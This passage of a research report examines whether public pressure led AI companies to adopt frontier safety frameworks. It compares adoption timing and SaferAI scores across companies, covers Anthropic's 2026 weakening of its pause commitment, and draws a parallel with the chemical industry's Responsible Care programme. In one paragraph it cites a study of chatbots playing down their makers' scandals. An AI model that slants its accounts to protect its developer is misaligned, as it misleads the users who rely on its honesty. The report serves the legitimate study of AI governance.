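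- No company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the security needed against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The dates suggest that Anthropic was also influenced by how close its models were to the old thresholds. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the old one would not have forced a pause, because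 the required security was already in place, and Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage risks that partly served the threshold's purpose. Still, the commitment was probably easier to make when models that could test it were years away.

OpenAI's competitor clause, from April 2025, has stricter conditions. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had actually changed, say publicly that it was adjusting them, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. It came ten months before Anthropic's 2026 retreat, although one of the index's reviewers blamed that retreat for undermining frameworks across the industry.

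### Whether promises followed pressure down and up

Federal pressure fell sharply after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. If companies' promises depend on public pressure, they should have weakened after January 2025. OpenAI added its clause three months after Trump took office, and Anthropic rewrote its framework thirteen months after. Anthropic named the political climate as one of its reasons, which is unusually direct support for the prediction.

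Anthropic's explanation fits the prediction less well on a closer reading. The company mainly cited the collective action problem and did not say that it felt less watched. On this account, the change in Washington mattered because it made regulation of competitors unlikely, and Anthropic might have kept its promise if it had expected such regulation, even if no one had criticized its own conduct. The wording also flatters Anthropic by putting much of the blame on others.

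Competition explains one earlier change better than a fall in public pressure does. Anthropic added its broad exception for careless competitors in October 2024, three weeks before the election that returned Trump to office. Joe Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and the Paris deadline was four months away.

Some states kept up the pressure after January 2025. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois required independent audits. American companies faced a friendlier president and stricter states, and they responded by writing fuller legal documents and weaker promises to pause. They could do both without breaking SB 53 because it requires a framework but not a pause.

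During 2026 concern grew again. The Future of Life Institute describes alarm among governments and banks at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend a related model, Fable 5, within days of its release. The order was not public pressure, but it ended any impression that the federal government would not intervene. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A single poll cannot measure a rise in concern, but this one shows that most of the public wanted the companies to slow down by then.

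The written promises did not recover in the same way, and no company is known to have restored an unconditional pause commitment. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company has that freedom. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that helps govern the company, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This improved oversight but did not restore the old promise. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. None offered to stop first, and all three wanted other leading companies to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

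On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Neither SB 53 nor any published promise is known to have required the delay. Losing six weeks is a real disadvantage for a company in close competition with OpenAI and Google, so the delay is better evidence of restraint than more policy text would be.

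The delay is weaker evidence that public opinion caused the restraint. It came less than two months after the poll, but it also followed a year of rapid progress that had worried people inside the companies. Amodei announced it in an essay calling for laws to slow the whole industry, so he may have wanted to show legislators that a delay was possible. The effect on safety may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

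## Whether more exposed companies adopted earlier and more fully

Whether the more exposed companies published frameworks earlier and promised more in them depends heavily on how exposure is measured. An ideal measure would count only demands that concerned severe AI risks and were made before the company adopted its framework. No available measure meets both conditions.

### Four measures of exposure

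News counts are the easiest measure of exposure to find. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) examines whether chatbots play down their makers' scandals. To find the scandals, Finke and Casper collected stories from the New York Times and from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. For April 2024 to April 2026, they list 775 items about OpenAI, 755 about Google, 419 about Meta, 405 about Anthropic, 99 each about xAI and DeepSeek, 28 about Mistral and 25 about Alibaba. Z.ai had 14 and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had 13.

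Apart from Anthropic, these companies adopted frameworks in order of how much news coverage they received. OpenAI came first, then Google, Meta, xAI and, much later, DeepSeek, while the four with the least coverage have no known framework. The match is surprisingly close, but the count of stories starts after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks. It also includes stories about Google and Meta that have little to do with AI, because the researchers searched for everything the newspaper had tagged with those companies' names. They left out Microsoft because the service they used to access models offered too few from Microsoft.

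Microsoft would probably not have fit the pattern of more exposed companies adopting frameworks earlier. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted words in headlines about AI from before any framework existed. "Google" appeared 476 times, "Microsoft" 441 and "OpenAI" 216, though the last figure understates OpenAI's prominence because "ChatGPT" appeared 2,041 times. Microsoft was about as prominent as Google but published its framework nine months after Google did.

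The match is also much worse with a wider range of newspapers. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring firm Carma, analysed 12,000 articles that 500 outlets in 37 markets published in 2025. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic had 4%. Among models, DeepSeek had 19%, second to ChatGPT and well ahead of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If worldwide attention made companies adopt frameworks, DeepSeek should have adopted one early and Anthropic late.

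News coverage also doesn't always put a company under pressure. Carma classed 57% of the AI coverage as positive. Finke and Casper had an AI model rate how much each story could damage the company's reputation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.0 for xAI, 5.0 for Meta, 3.9 for Google, 3.7 for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic and 0.5 for Mistral, whose coverage seems to have been friendly. Among the five American developers, the two with the most damaging coverage published last and the one with the least damaging coverage published first. The pressure explanation predicts the opposite, although carelessness about safety may both delay a company's framework and attract bad press.

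Appearances before legislatures are a closer measure of political pressure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 102 AI-related witnesses in US congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. About 38 of the 2025 witnesses (37%) came from industry. These totals aren't broken down by company, but individual hearings allow some comparison. In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist testified, while Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Meta met the Senate majority leader in private (GZERO Media's *AI comes to Capitol Hill*). Microsoft and Nvidia published frameworks about seventeen months later. An IBM executive had testified alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman in May 2023, but IBM has never published a framework that METR counts.

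A hearing can also be an opportunity for the witness. The witnesses listed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, from May 2025, were Altman, Microsoft's president, and the heads of two hardware and computing companies. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that all four urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI. Counting Altman's appearance as pressure on OpenAI would therefore be a mistake.

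Lobbying figures have a similar problem, since they measure how hard a company presses politicians. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that Microsoft had 63 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, Meta 55 and Amazon 48. These are the three first-round signatories that waited until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Companies with that many lobbyists may have had other ways to satisfy politicians, but the 2025 figures are too late to test this.

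Summit invitations add very little evidence. The UK government listed safety policies from seven companies for the Bletchley summit in 2023, the same seven that had made the first round of White House commitments that July. The Seoul summit is no more useful, because its public list contains only companies that signed and would omit any that governments approached but that refused.

The remaining measure of exposure is the round in which a company made its commitments to the White House. After the first seven companies, the administration secured commitments from eight more in September 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The first round has two advantages over news counts for testing the predictions. It concerned AI specifically, and it came two months before the first framework, so no framework could have influenced it. Its main weakness is that officials called the companies they thought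 were leading the field, so the measure reflects capability almost as much as pressure. It also doesn't distinguish between companies within the first round, so OpenAI and Inflection AI count as equally exposed.

### The companies compared

The main measure of exposure in the table is the White House round, and Finke and Casper's news counts are included where they exist. A first-round company fits the timing prediction if it published its framework before the Seoul summit. Any other company fits if it published in February 2025 or later, or not at all. A first-round company fits the fullness prediction if its SaferAI score is above the median of 18%, and any other company fits if its score is below.

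| Company | White House round | News items | First framework | SaferAI score | Fits on timing? | Fits on fullness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First | 775 | December 2023 | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | First | 755 (all Google) | May 2024 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | First | 419 | February 2025 | 21% | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | First | 405 | September 2023 | 34% | Yes | Yes |
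| Microsoft | First | – | February 2025 | 18% | No | At the median |
| Amazon | First | – | February 2025 | 18% | No | At the median |
| Inflection AI | First | – | None | – | No | – |
| Nvidia | Second | – | By March 2025 | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Second | – | February 2025 | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Second | – | None | – | Yes | – |
| xAI | None | 99 | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | Yes | Yes |
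| G42 | None | – | February 2025 | 24% | Yes | No |
| Magic | None | – | Mid-2024 | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | None | – | June 2024 | 10% | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None | 99 | December 2026 | – | Yes | – |
| Mistral | None | 28 | None | – | Yes | – |
| Alibaba | None | 25 | None | – | Yes | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 14 | None | – | Yes | – |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | None | – | Yes | – |

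Sixteen of the 22 companies fit on timing, but eight of those are companies outside the first round that published nothing, which almost any explanation would predict. Within the first round, only three of seven fit, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were late and Inflection AI never published. Outside the first round, only Magic and Naver do not fit.

Companies' exposure matches how fully they adopted safety frameworks better than how early they did. Of the twelve companies with a score, nine fit the pattern, Microsoft and Amazon are exactly at the median, and only G42 clearly does not fit.

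Some of these answers would change with another measure of exposure. xAI counts as unexposed because it never joined the White House commitments, but Carma found that Musk received 27% of the coverage of AI leaders, second only to Altman's 33%. If exposure were measured by coverage, xAI would fit neither prediction.

### A worked example with SaferAI's scores

The table's yes-or-no answers don't show how large the differences are. SaferAI's scores allow a more exact test of how fully companies adopted safety frameworks, using only addition and counting.

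Of the twelve companies, the six that signed in the first White House round scored 34, 33, 21, 20, 18 and 18, an average of 24.0%. The other six scored 24, 16, 16, 11, 10 and 8, an average of 14.2%. The more exposed group's average is almost ten points higher.

With so few companies, a lead of that size could be luck. If the White House round had nothing to do with fullness, any six of the twelve companies would have been equally likely to be the first-round group. There are 924 ways to choose six companies from twelve. The highest possible total is 150, and 16 of the 924 choices total 144 or more. Luck alone would therefore produce a result at least this good 1.7% of the time.

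All sixteen of those choices include both Anthropic and OpenAI. To reach 144, a group must be within six points of the best possible total. Replacing Google DeepMind with Nvidia in the best group lowers the total by only four points, but replacing OpenAI with the highest scorer left over lowers it by fifteen. The result therefore depends heavily on the two highest scorers both being in the first round.

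The result depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the four remaining first-round companies average 19.3%, and the other six still average 14.2%. Of the 210 ways to choose four companies from these ten, 16 (7.6%) give an average at least as high as 19.3%. Most researchers would not find that convincing. If Anthropic and OpenAI wrote full frameworks for other reasons, such as their early work with METR, there is little left for exposure to explain.

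Leaving out G42 strengthens the pattern, and there is a case for doing so because SaferAI helped write its framework. Without G42, the six first-round companies have the six highest scores of the remaining eleven. Only one of the 462 ways to choose six companies from eleven gives that result. Leaving out Anthropic and OpenAI as well makes it one in 126. But G42 is the clearest exception to the prediction, so removing it is bound to improve the fit. SaferAI's help may explain why G42's score is so high, but G42 still chose to publish a fuller framework than Microsoft or Amazon did.

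METR's count of nine common elements, as updated in December 2025, gives a similar result. The first-round companies average 8.8 elements and the others 6.0, and only 7 of the 924 ways to choose six companies from the twelve give a gap at least as large. This result depends less on Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, 5 of the 210 ways to choose four companies from the remaining ten give a gap at least as large as the actual one. The count is a cruder measure, though, because five of the six first-round companies have all nine elements, which makes Microsoft's framework as full as Anthropic's.

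Time may also explain part of the gap, because SaferAI scored recent versions of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists revised frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, dated between April and September 2025. Those four companies scored 27% on average, while Amazon and Microsoft, which seem not to have revised their frameworks by then, scored 18% each.

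The eight signatories of the Seoul commitments that published nothing are missing from the calculation because SaferAI had no document to score. Only one of them, Inflection AI, was in the first round, so six of the seven first-round companies published a framework, compared with six of the other thirteen signatories. Leaving out the companies that published nothing hides part of this difference between the groups. It also limits the less exposed group to companies that had some reason to write a framework, such as G42's need for American chips, and these may have written fuller ones than a typical company with little exposure would have.

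Giving each of the eight a score of zero would make the first-round average 20.6% and the other average 6.5%. Only 322 of the 77,520 possible choices (0.4%) would produce a gap at least as large. This probably overstates the support for the pressure explanation, because a zero treats publishing nothing as having a very thin framework, when the company may have stopped building large models, as 01.AI had.

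The same method can be applied to timing by replacing each company's score with its place in the order of publication. The first-round companies came 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 6th, 9th and 10th. These places add up to 31, and 111 of the 924 possible choices of six companies (12%) have a total that low or lower. The evidence comes entirely from the first three adopters. Among the nine later ones, the first-round companies have an average place of 8.3 and the others 7.8, so the more exposed companies were, if anything, slightly later. That difference means little, because most of the nine published within days of each other before the Paris summit.

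All these percentages deal only with luck. They would be just as low if capability, not pressure, lay behind the fuller frameworks.

### How companies kept their White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also compared the White House rounds, but used a different outcome. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers or pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. They scored all sixteen signatories on what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

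The seven first-round companies scored an average of 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. (The second group's individual scores in the paper average 42.9%, apparently because one is misprinted.) OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed alone a year after the first round, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

Wang and colleagues also compared the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, with the other ten companies. The members average 74.4% and the others 40.7%. This nearly repeats the comparison between first-round companies and the rest, because the six members are the first-round companies without Inflection AI. They are also the six first-round companies in the worked example. Exposure, forum membership and a leading position in AI coincide so closely that none of these comparisons can separate them.

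Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the gap exists because the first group's business practices were already better aligned with the commitments. If so, the White House started with companies that were already doing much of what it asked. The researchers also considered whether the first group had simply had more time to publish evidence, but thought this unlikely to matter much because both groups had had more than fifteen months. They do not offer pressure as an explanation.

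Their reading is plausible. The commitments suit companies that train large models, and the second group included firms such as Palantir and Scale AI, whose main business is something else. A promise to protect model weights means little for a company that has few of them. Inflection AI's score also supports the hypothesis. The company was in the first round but scored only 36.7%, the same as Palantir and Scale AI, so an early invitation to the White House was evidently not enough to produce a good record.

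The study is also only indirect evidence about safety frameworks. Many of its indicators cover other things, such as labelling AI-generated images or supporting education, and a company could score well on those without having any thresholds. The study does show that the gap between the rounds is not unique to SaferAI's scoring. It does not cover xAI, G42, Magic, Naver or any Chinese developer, because none of them made the White House commitments.

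### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's index is one of the few assessments that grade Western and Chinese companies on the same scale. Its July 2026 grades for safety frameworks were B− for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C− for Meta, D for xAI, D− for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

The four first-round companies have the four highest grades. If exposure made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The order of the grades also roughly follows Finke and Casper's news counts, though Anthropic is again much higher than expected from its coverage.

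But xAI was the only one of the other five with a published framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. So the grades mostly separate companies with a framework from those without one, and add little about whether exposure makes frameworks fuller. The grades also aren't fully independent of SaferAI's scores. The institute's reviewers chose their own grades, but they worked from SaferAI's list of indicators and from evidence that SaferAI had helped supply.

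The lowest grades are hard to interpret. According to the institute, the grades of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, largely reflect Chinese regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, partly because of their safety teams, while DeepSeek got an F under the same regulation.

A high grade doesn't mean that a company follows its framework, either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which drew on the companies' own survey answers, lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks and OpenAI as still implementing its own. xAI had promised much less than OpenAI, so it had less to implement.

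The index also predates DeepSeek's policy by five months. DeepSeek's grade would almost certainly rise from an F if the reviewers assessed it again, and the company might overtake xAI, which has had far more critics in the American press.

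## Other explanations for the same pattern

The fact that the more exposed companies wrote fuller frameworks is unlikely to be due to luck, but public pressure is only one possible cause. Companies may also have adopted frameworks because their founders and staff feared AI, because they had the most capable models, or because other companies had adopted them. They may have wanted to influence the law, or to satisfy a customer, investor or foreign government. The best evidence on each of these explanations comes from comparing pairs of companies where it predicts a different result than public pressure does.

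### Founders and safety staff who feared AI

If beliefs drove adoption, companies whose leaders and safety staff already feared catastrophic risks should have adopted frameworks first, even if few outsiders were watching. Anthropic and Meta are the best pair for testing this. Politicians and journalists had criticised Meta for years and had scrutinised Anthropic much less. But Anthropic's founders worried about AI, while Meta's chief AI scientist thought the talk of extinction was misguided. Anthropic published its framework almost seventeen months before Meta, which is the order we would expect if beliefs drove adoption, but not if public pressure did.

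Beliefs about AI risk are also consistent with the behavior of Google DeepMind, whose researchers were studying dangerous capabilities before any government minister asked about them, and Mistral, whose chief executive is scornful of American talk about AI safety. They don't explain xAI, whose founder had warned about AI for a decade but produced a late and thin framework. They also don't explain why Amazon, Microsoft and G42 published frameworks, since none of the three was known for worrying about AI risk.

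Safety staff also have a practical reason to want a framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by an Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, describes how the company made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and it got done partly because everyone knew leadership had publicly committed to it. If a company's leaders won't make such a commitment, its safety staff can't use one to win over other teams.

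### The most capable models

If capability drove adoption, companies with the best models should have published safety frameworks first, and companies far behind should not have published them at all. Comparing Google and Microsoft helps separate the effect of capability from that of public pressure. They were about equally prominent in early headlines about AI and made the same White House commitments on the same day, but Google was training its own leading models while Microsoft mostly relied on OpenAI's. Google published its framework nine months before Microsoft, which fits the capability explanation.

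The three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also had the strongest models in early 2024. No measure of exposure distinguishes those three from the other companies as clearly. Their leaders had also warned about AI, so their early publication could be explained by either capability or beliefs. xAI is a more useful case because its founder was worried about AI from the start, but it had no leading model until early 2025. It published its draft framework a week before Grok 3, and that timing fits capability much better than beliefs.

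After the Seoul summit, capability explains much less about which companies adopted frameworks. Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic all published frameworks without having leading models, and DeepSeek waited two years after releasing a model stronger than the one Anthropic had when it adopted its framework.

Capability works better as an explanation of what developers with weaker models wrote. Cohere, Naver and Magic have the three lowest SaferAI scores. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. For example, Cohere's framework covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are reasonable concerns for a company whose models are far from able to help build a weapon.

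### Imitation and the Frontier Model Forum

If companies copied each other, frameworks should spread quickly between companies in close contact and resemble one another. Naver published its framework 31 days after Google DeepMind, with nearly the same intervals between tests. Naver had attracted almost no attention from Western politicians, so if pressure explained the timing, it should have published much later.

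Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its safety policy. In the 2025 version, it said it hoped the policy would be a "prototype for other companies". In 2026 it described its plan for a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. It said the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". But Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, and Google DeepMind took eight months. METR had also been working with OpenAI since before Anthropic first published its policy.

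Companies may have copied one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments, the Forum's six members took the top six places. But joining earlier did not make Microsoft adopt a framework sooner. It released its own in the same month as Amazon and Meta, after the other three founders had published theirs. Amazon also took more than sixteen months to release its framework after announcing its investment in Anthropic.

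Copying affected the contents of frameworks more than their dates. Microsoft used the same four risk levels as OpenAI, but companies were apparently more willing to copy lists of dangers than rules that would let someone challenge their managers. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best governance practices found among its peers would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. This was the largest gap of the assessment's four dimensions, even though appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science.

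### Shaping or forestalling the law

A company might publish a framework to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. This is hardly an alternative explanation to public pressure, because the company is responding to politicians, even though they have not yet passed anything. A company might also publish a framework so that a later law will resemble what it already does, and it can have this motive even when no politician is making demands.

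Both motives should be strongest where a law is close. By early 2025 the European Union's AI Act was already law in Mistral's home market, while a proposed Canadian AI law had died in January, a month before Cohere, a Canadian company, published its framework. The legal explanation therefore makes Mistral the more likely adopter, but Mistral didn't publish a framework. The outcome fits the pressure explanation better, because Cohere had made the White House commitments and Mistral had not.

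Cohere and Mistral are an imperfect comparison because Cohere sells in Europe too. Mistral also had a more direct way to influence the law, since the French government was already arguing against strict rules for companies like it.

The timing of the American frameworks also fits poorly with the legal explanation. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs just over four months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and weeks after Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. They had less American law to forestall than in the previous summer, although the European Code of Practice was still to come.

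Anthropic's wish to shape legislation through voluntary policies is well documented. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an employee who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains that a safeguard would be easier to require by law, both politically and practically, once many companies had adopted it. If governments wanted strong rules, the voluntary practices would serve as a minimum, and if they didn't, those practices might be the best anyone could get. Anthropic's later support for SB 53 fits this account. OpenAI's opposition to the bill looks more like a wish to prevent legislation, though its position in 2025 is weak evidence of its motives in 2023.

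### Customers, investors and foreign governments

A company that needs something from a demanding buyer or government can be expected to adopt a framework even if journalists ignore the company. The two Seoul signatories in Abu Dhabi fit this explanation. Both faced equally little Western scrutiny, but G42, which needed American licences for its chips, published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute did not.

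Ordinary customers seem much less demanding than the American government. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), reports that Siemens was building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing products, although Alibaba has no known safety framework. The AI company Lindy moved entirely from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek's V4, which cut the cost of running its models by about 95%. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework, while DeepSeek had none when the commentary appeared in August.

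The same commentary says European businesses were worried about losing access to American models overnight after Washington restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Regulators have been more concerned about the risks of the replacements. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators think companies may be exposing themselves to significant risk without realising it. If so, many buyers are not asking developers for safety frameworks.

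European law gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to publish a safety policy than their customers do. DeepSeek published one four months after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, but Alibaba has published nothing comparable. There is even less evidence that investors had an influence. DeepSeek was raising money shortly before it published its policy, but no investor is known to have asked for one.

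| Explanation | Pair that separates it from pressure | Result favours | Also fits | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Anthropic published before Meta | Beliefs | Google DeepMind, Mistral | xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, G42 |
| Capability | Google published before Microsoft | Capability | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Cohere, G42, Naver, Magic, DeepSeek |
| Imitation | Naver published a month after Google DeepMind | Imitation | Possibly OpenAI | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft |
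| Influencing law | Cohere published, Mistral did not | Pressure | Anthropic | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Customers, investors and foreign governments | G42 published, the Technology Innovation Institute did not | Foreign governments | Naver | Alibaba, Mistral |

Public pressure is the best explanation for only one of the five pairs. This is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because anyone choosing the pairs already knows how they turned out. Comparing Meta with Zhipu, for instance, would have supported the pressure explanation, since both publish model weights and both signed the Seoul commitments, but only Meta, which is heavily scrutinised, kept its promise. None of the other explanations fits every case either. Capability best explains the three companies that published frameworks before Seoul, while foreign governments and business interests better explain G42 and Naver.

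### Three faults in the comparison

Companies partly choose their exposure, although the comparison treats it as something that happens to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, went to the Senate in July 2023 and warned about biological attacks using AI. A company whose leaders worry about such risks will seek out politicians and will also want a safety framework, so it will look exposed and adopt early even if the politicians have no influence on it. The comparison therefore overstates the effect of pressure.

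Copying can also make public pressure look less influential than it was. The British technology secretary's request in 2023 may have pushed Google DeepMind towards adopting its framework, and Naver seems to have borrowed from that framework. If so, British pressure indirectly influenced a South Korean company that no British politician had mentioned. Naver would still count as a company that adopted early without being exposed to pressure, and therefore as evidence against the pressure explanation.

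Pressure on one company can also spread to others because the public doesn't distinguish carefully between them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that when companies fail to regulate themselves, the whole industry often suffers. An AI company with a good reputation may therefore adopt a framework because of a competitor's scandal.

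Government influence is the hardest explanation to separate from public pressure. The Seoul commitments had no legal force, so they count as public pressure here. But the governments that invited companies to sign could also regulate them, buy from them or refuse them licences. Amazon sells cloud services to governments, and it may have signed to please a customer, to avoid future rules, or because ministers passed on voters' worries. Its signature would have been the same in each case. The response of a company that neither sold to governments nor expected regulation would be better evidence about public pressure alone, but governments have little reason to invite such a company.

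### The best case for pressure and the best case against it

Supporters of the pressure explanation can argue that comparing companies misses most of the effect of public pressure. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes that American trade associations impose on their members and found that such codes arise in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI has fit this description since the release of ChatGPT. No company had a safety framework before then, and a year later the two most prominent specialist developers had both promised or published one. On this view, public concern pushed the whole industry towards frameworks, and differences in beliefs or capability only determined which companies adopted them first.

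Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. This would explain why xAI, whose founder was used to bad press, responded less than others, and why a deadline with ministers watching produced so many frameworks in two weeks.

ChatGPT alarmed the public and spurred on developers at the same time, and both effects reached every company. This weakens the argument because there is no unexposed group of companies to compare with the rest.

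*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* offers the strongest case against public pressure as the explanation, because its author helped develop the idea of safety frameworks and pitch it to companies. The author lists three goals from 2023, which were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that could later become law, and to build agreement about the risks. Answering critics was not among them. The author also attributes Anthropic's 2026 retreat from its pause commitment mainly to design flaws in the old policy, and denies that a recent loss of hope for regulation prompted it. For example, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, so staff felt pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it.

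This account is better evidence about why people proposed frameworks than about why most companies accepted them. Its author works for Anthropic and has an interest in presenting the idea favorably. The author also allows that some companies with little interest in reducing risk may have made commitments only "to look good", and expects those companies to abandon them once they become burdensome.

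According to this account, embarrassment is also important after adoption, because a company that has announced a standard will work to avoid falling short of it. The author expects outsiders to push companies to write better risk reports by comparing them, and expects the strength of that push to depend on how worried people are about AI. Public pressure could therefore matter more for whether companies follow their frameworks than for whether they write them.

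### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry offers a much larger comparison. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care.

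The association's members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution, but not by a specific amount. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

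In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members across about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the chemicals that plants release. Because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

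Large companies were more likely to take part, as were those that specialised in chemicals or had well-known names. The researchers measured name recognition by asking business students whether they recognised each company or its brands. Participants also polluted more than similar companies and tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox had predicted this, reasoning that companies likely to attract criticism gain most from the programme's good name.

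These results seem to support the first prediction about AI companies, that more exposed companies adopt earlier, and they come from a far larger sample. But companies joined Responsible Care by belonging to a trade association founded in 1872, and most of the 130 participants in 1990 had probably become members for other reasons, such as lobbying. The study therefore shows that prominent companies belonged to the group that adopted a code, but it is weaker evidence that prominence made each of them want a code.

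In King and Lenox's main analysis, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members when each was compared with similar companies. In a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not made its members improve faster.

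Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to correct for companies choosing whether to participate, for example by using whether a company had belonged to the association before the programme began. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while average pollution was falling by 4% a year. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) point out that economists disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general. Responsible Care does seem to have considerably reduced industrial accidents among its members.

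Joining a programme and performing well under it are therefore separate outcomes, and pressure can affect them differently. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade King and Lenox studied. Lenox attributed the long-term clean-up mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Improvement sped up after Responsible Care began, but mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards companies that had not joined. If so, joining protected members from some of the pressure that might have made them cleaner.

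A safety framework could protect an AI company in the same way. Once the company has published one, critics can no longer complain that it has no policy, and they will find it much harder to prove that it doesn't follow the policy. The adoption dates and SaferAI's scores are therefore comparable to data on which chemical companies joined Responsible Care, not to data on whether they reduced pollution.

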